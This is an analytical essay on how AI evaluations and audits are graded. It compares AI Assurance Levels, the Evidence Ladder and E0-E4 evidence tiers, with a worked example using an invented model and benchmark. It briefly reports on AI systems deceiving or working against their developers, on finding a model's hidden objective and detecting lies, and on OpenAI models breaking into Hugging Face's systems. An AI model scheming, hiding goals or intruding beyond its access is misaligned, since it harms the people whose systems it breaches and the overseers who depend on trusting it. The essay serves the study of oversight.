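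On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and researchers. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

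That is close to AAL-2 in length and access but narrower in scope. These initial assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, while an AAL-2 audit also covers broader company practices. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

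More audits should follow. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. President Trump summed it up by saying the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

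AAL-3 now looks unlikely by early 2027, because a four-month pilot in which the company can request redactions falls far short of a multiyear engagement with authority to examine anything. Brundage and colleagues also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. That arrangement works for one nonprofit but could hardly fund a whole profession.

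### The Evidence Ladder

*The Evidence Ladder* (Bouzoukas, 2025) sets out five levels of proof for AI systems. It is motivated by cases in which institutions trusted AI too readily. In one, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home mainly because of a mistaken facial-recognition match. Such systems had usually been tested, but nobody had agreed how much proof to require before letting them affect people's lives.

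| Level | Proof | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's tests on selected or historical data, and success stories | Whether it works for real people in varied conditions |
| 2 | Simulations, or tests on data held back from training | Long-term behaviour, side effects and how users adapt |
| 3 | An independent audit or peer review | How it behaves inside a real institution |
| 4 | A limited trial in real use, with monitoring and a way to withdraw it | Whether the results hold in other places, periods and communities |
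| 5 | Certification by a regulator or standards body, with continuing review | Nothing listed |

The required level depends on how serious a decision is and how easily someone can reverse it. Level 1 or 2 is enough for product recommendations that people can ignore. A tool that sorts customer-service requests needs Level 2 or 3. Screening job applicants requires Level 3 and a monitored Level 4 pilot. Deciding who gets welfare payments requires a Level 4 pilot followed by Level 5. The AALs have no comparable table matching uses to levels.

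In Bouzoukas's hiring example, Level 3 has outside auditors test the tool on data its developers haven't seen and compare selection and error rates between groups of applicants. At Level 4, two business units use it for six months, and applicants and managers can opt out. If a group's selection rate falls below an agreed threshold for two weeks in a row, the employer pauses the tool and investigates.

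The ladder leaves a lot to the people using it, as the pause rule shows. Suppose 40 people from one group apply each week, the tool selects 25% of them on average, and the threshold is 20%. The weekly rate will fall below 20% by chance about 18% of the time. Under the pause rule, the chance of at least one false pause over 26 weeks is then roughly one in two. With 400 applicants a week, false pauses would be rare, but both trials would count as Level 4.

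Bouzoukas also asks at every level which people the evidence covers. A diagnostic tool might do well in a large, well-staffed hospital and then be used in clinics with too few nurses and unreliable internet. This question is a valuable addition because a carefully run trial can still involve the wrong people. The empty cell at Level 5 is less helpful, because a certified system can be as wrong as any other until continuing review catches its faults, and review should be expected to catch only some of them.

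### The E0 to E4 tiers

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used evidence tiers to summarise research on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system proposes changes to its own instructions, tools or training, keeps those that seem to help, and repeats the process. Researchers hope the system also becomes better at improving itself. The paper examined 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems in these terms.

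| Tier | Evidence in the study | Studies (of 90) |
|---|---|---:|
| E0 | A demonstration with no measurements | 2 |
| E1 | A gain only on the tasks used during development | 7 |
| E2 | A gain on tasks at least partly separate from development | 36 |
| E3 | E2, plus separate checks of each round or of repeat runs | 32 |
| E4 | E3, plus a comparison of improvement methods with equal resources | 13 |

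A gain at E1 can come entirely from luck. Suppose a system proposes 99 changes that make no real difference, tests each one, and keeps any that beats the best score so far. If the errors are independent, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest yet, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The final score will also be too high, just as the luckiest of 100 equally good versions of Wren scored about three points above its true success rate.

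Showing that the system has become better at improving itself is harder, because the system and its method of improvement change together. A new method might add 80 points to a weak program and an old one only 10 to a strong program, simply because the weak program was easier to improve. Researchers can separate the effect of the method from that of the starting program by giving both methods copies of the same program and equal resources. In one study that did this, the new method added 7.2 points and the old one 4.9.

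Of the 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, 11 reached E4, the top tier, but only four made this comparison. Studies can also reach the top tier with weaker comparisons, such as running the process with and without changes to the method. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the tiers as a summary and prefer to match each claim with the evidence needed to support it.

The counts are probably somewhat too high. A language model did most of the coding, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. Of the 29 sampled studies that remained eligible, 83% had at least partly separate tests, compared with 94% of the studies outside the sample.

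### Grading one public benchmark result

Suppose Wren's company runs Lockpick, the invented benchmark of 1,000 published requests for help with cyberattacks. Wren gives no working help with any of them, and the executives offer this result as grounds for release.

| Scheme | What it grades | Grade for this result | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | An audit | None | An outside audit |
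| Evidence Ladder | The proof behind a use | Level 1, or perhaps 2 | An independent audit, then a trial |
| E0 to E4 | A study's design | E1 or E2, by analogy | Little that is relevant to release |

The result gets no AAL because the company ran the test itself. If outsiders spent three weeks testing Wren and ran private tests alongside Lockpick, their work could qualify as AAL-1. The executives would still have to decide whether AAL-1 was enough for a release.

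The company's test is Level 1 on the Evidence Ladder. It might reach Level 2 if the company could show that Lockpick's questions weren't in Wren's training data. The ladder requires a Level 4 trial and then certification when the harm could be serious and irreversible, so by its standard the executives shouldn't release Wren based on Lockpick alone. But it is hard to see how to run such a trial, because a limited release to vetted customers would reveal little about how criminals would use Wren, and a release to criminals would cause the harm that the trial was supposed to prevent. Like the medical-device standard V&V 40, the ladder works better for a single use than for a general-purpose model such as Wren, whose many uses belong at different levels.

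The lower E tiers can be applied to release decisions by analogy, though they weren't designed for them. If engineers used Wren's Lockpick score to guide its training, the result is E1. If they never used Lockpick during development, it is E2. It could also be E2 if they used Lockpick only to choose the final version, because E2 accepts partial separation. For E3 or E4, they would have to study the process that produced Wren, which the executives don't need to know about to judge whether Wren is dangerous.

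All three schemes put this result at or near the bottom. The AALs and the upper levels of the ladder reward separating the evaluator from the company, while the E tiers reward separating the test from development. A company can therefore reach E4 by evaluating its own system on new questions. None of the schemes has a rule about sample size, so a run of 100 requests with no failures would get the same grade as a run of 10,000 with none, although the first leaves open a failure rate of up to about 3% and the second only about 0.03%.

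### A single grade can hide a weakness

An audit can be strong in one respect and weak in another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked inside the company, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But they could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, so no AAL describes their investigation well.

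Goyal and colleagues also simulated audits by training small neural networks as auditors. They varied how much of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large its own network was. When the task was to measure whether a classifier favoured one group of people over another, more queries and a larger network helped more than seeing the model's internals. Seeing the internals was decisive for catching a developer who had substituted the model's answer to a different question. When the auditor had to detect lies by language models, most of the improvement came from seeing one internal layer.

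An auditor with deep access but few queries might therefore get a high AAL and still do a worse fairness audit than an auditor at AAL-1 with many queries. The exact trade-offs may not apply to real audits, because two of the three experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had built.

Auditors could be less independent at higher levels, because they spend longer inside the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this with waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and with outside payment at AAL-3. At AAL-4 they add several separate teams.

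Their main answer to the broader objection is that an audit report should state its scope, exclusions and limitations as well as its level. That helps only people who read more than the level. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes testing a developer's safety claims one by one, which seems better. An auditor could then have high confidence in the claim about Wren's malware filters and low confidence in the claim about who can copy its weights. If customers insist on a single grade, the safest choice is the lowest grade among the claims, as in NASA's 2008 standard for simulations.

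### Box-ticking and cost

The AALs depend largely on how long an audit lasts and what the auditors can see. A lazy audit firm could spend four months on site, collect every document on the list and find nothing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless to them as none. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same point.

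Brundage and colleagues themselves name box-ticking as a risk. They want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the investigation when something looks wrong. They also propose a body that can inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors, though Desai's company sells AI assurance services and could benefit from such rules. Bouzoukas suggests holding surprise audits and changing the test questions.

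These measures would help, but an accreditation body can still end up checking only paperwork. It could test auditors directly by giving them a model with a known hidden fault. Goyal and colleagues cite such an exercise, in which a team with access to the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, but a team limited to ordinary queries did not. An auditing firm that missed most planted faults wouldn't deserve a high level, however long its audits lasted.

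Cost is a stronger objection to some schemes than to others. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 only for companies at or near the frontier of AI development, which can generally afford it. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. Small developers would therefore struggle to compete if large customers came to expect AAL-2 from everyone.

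The Evidence Ladder has no such exemption. A five-person company that sells a hiring tool needs the same proof as a large one, because wrongly rejecting an applicant does the same harm whatever the company's size. Bouzoukas suggests shared templates and pooled test questions to reduce the cost. A shortage of auditors may be harder to fix. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and the richest companies could hire most of the qualified people.

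### High assurance of a bad result

If auditors find with high assurance that a company's safeguards don't work, the company can still advertise that it was "audited to AAL-3", and many customers will probably take that as a mark of quality. The word "certification", which Brundage and colleagues use for findings that remain valid, makes this misreading more likely.

Their examples are nearly all favourable, which could add to the confusion. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies will often have a chance to fix problems before the results are published. This is good for safety, but it affects how the public understands the levels. Suppose auditors find serious faults at four of ten companies, and three of the four fix them before publication. The public sees nine good reports and one bad one, and may come to treat a high level as a pass.

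The simplest way to keep an evaluation's verdict separate from its level is to print the verdict first, as in "Safeguards inadequate (high assurance)", and to forbid companies from quoting the level alone. Chen and colleagues separate them by assigning tiers based on a study's design, whatever its result. Their 90 studies include one reporting that its system had failed to improve as intended and six with mixed results. The Evidence Ladder is less clear, because Bouzoukas doesn't say whether a hiring tool that has had an independent audit but failed it stays at Level 3.

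An audit that finds a problem also needs a high assurance level less often than one that finds none. If an AAL-1 auditor gets Wren to produce working malware on the first afternoon, two more years of access won't make that finding much more certain.

### No known official adoption

No regulator or standards body is known to have adopted a scheme that grades individual AI evaluations by the uses they can support. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Researchers have begun to cite the AALs, for example in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

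The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a graded classification, but it has only two categories, lighter-touch and full evaluations, and these depend mainly on the model's stage in its life cycle. A company can't look up a benchmark and find out whether it is good enough for a release. In the ARIA pilot, Amironesei and colleagues refer to three "testing levels", but these are kinds of test (model testing, red-teaming and field testing) rather than grades of quality.

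The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets pass-or-fail conditions for independence, openness about methods and the use of several evaluators with different views. *Position* (2026) includes an inventory of official AI policies, sorted into four categories by how much access outsiders get. The paper assigned these categories, and the governments did no grading themselves. It placed the OECD's AI recommendation and Singapore's AI Verify in the category for behavioural access, the shallowest of the four.

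A regulator that wanted to set how rigorous an evaluation must be for each decision would have to combine parts of these proposals. The AALs describe audits in detail but don't match them to decisions. The Evidence Ladder does match types of proof to decisions, but it doesn't define how good a test must be. Illinois's annual audits of large AI developers begin in 2028, so auditors there will soon have to decide how deep an audit must go, even if there is no agreed scale by then.
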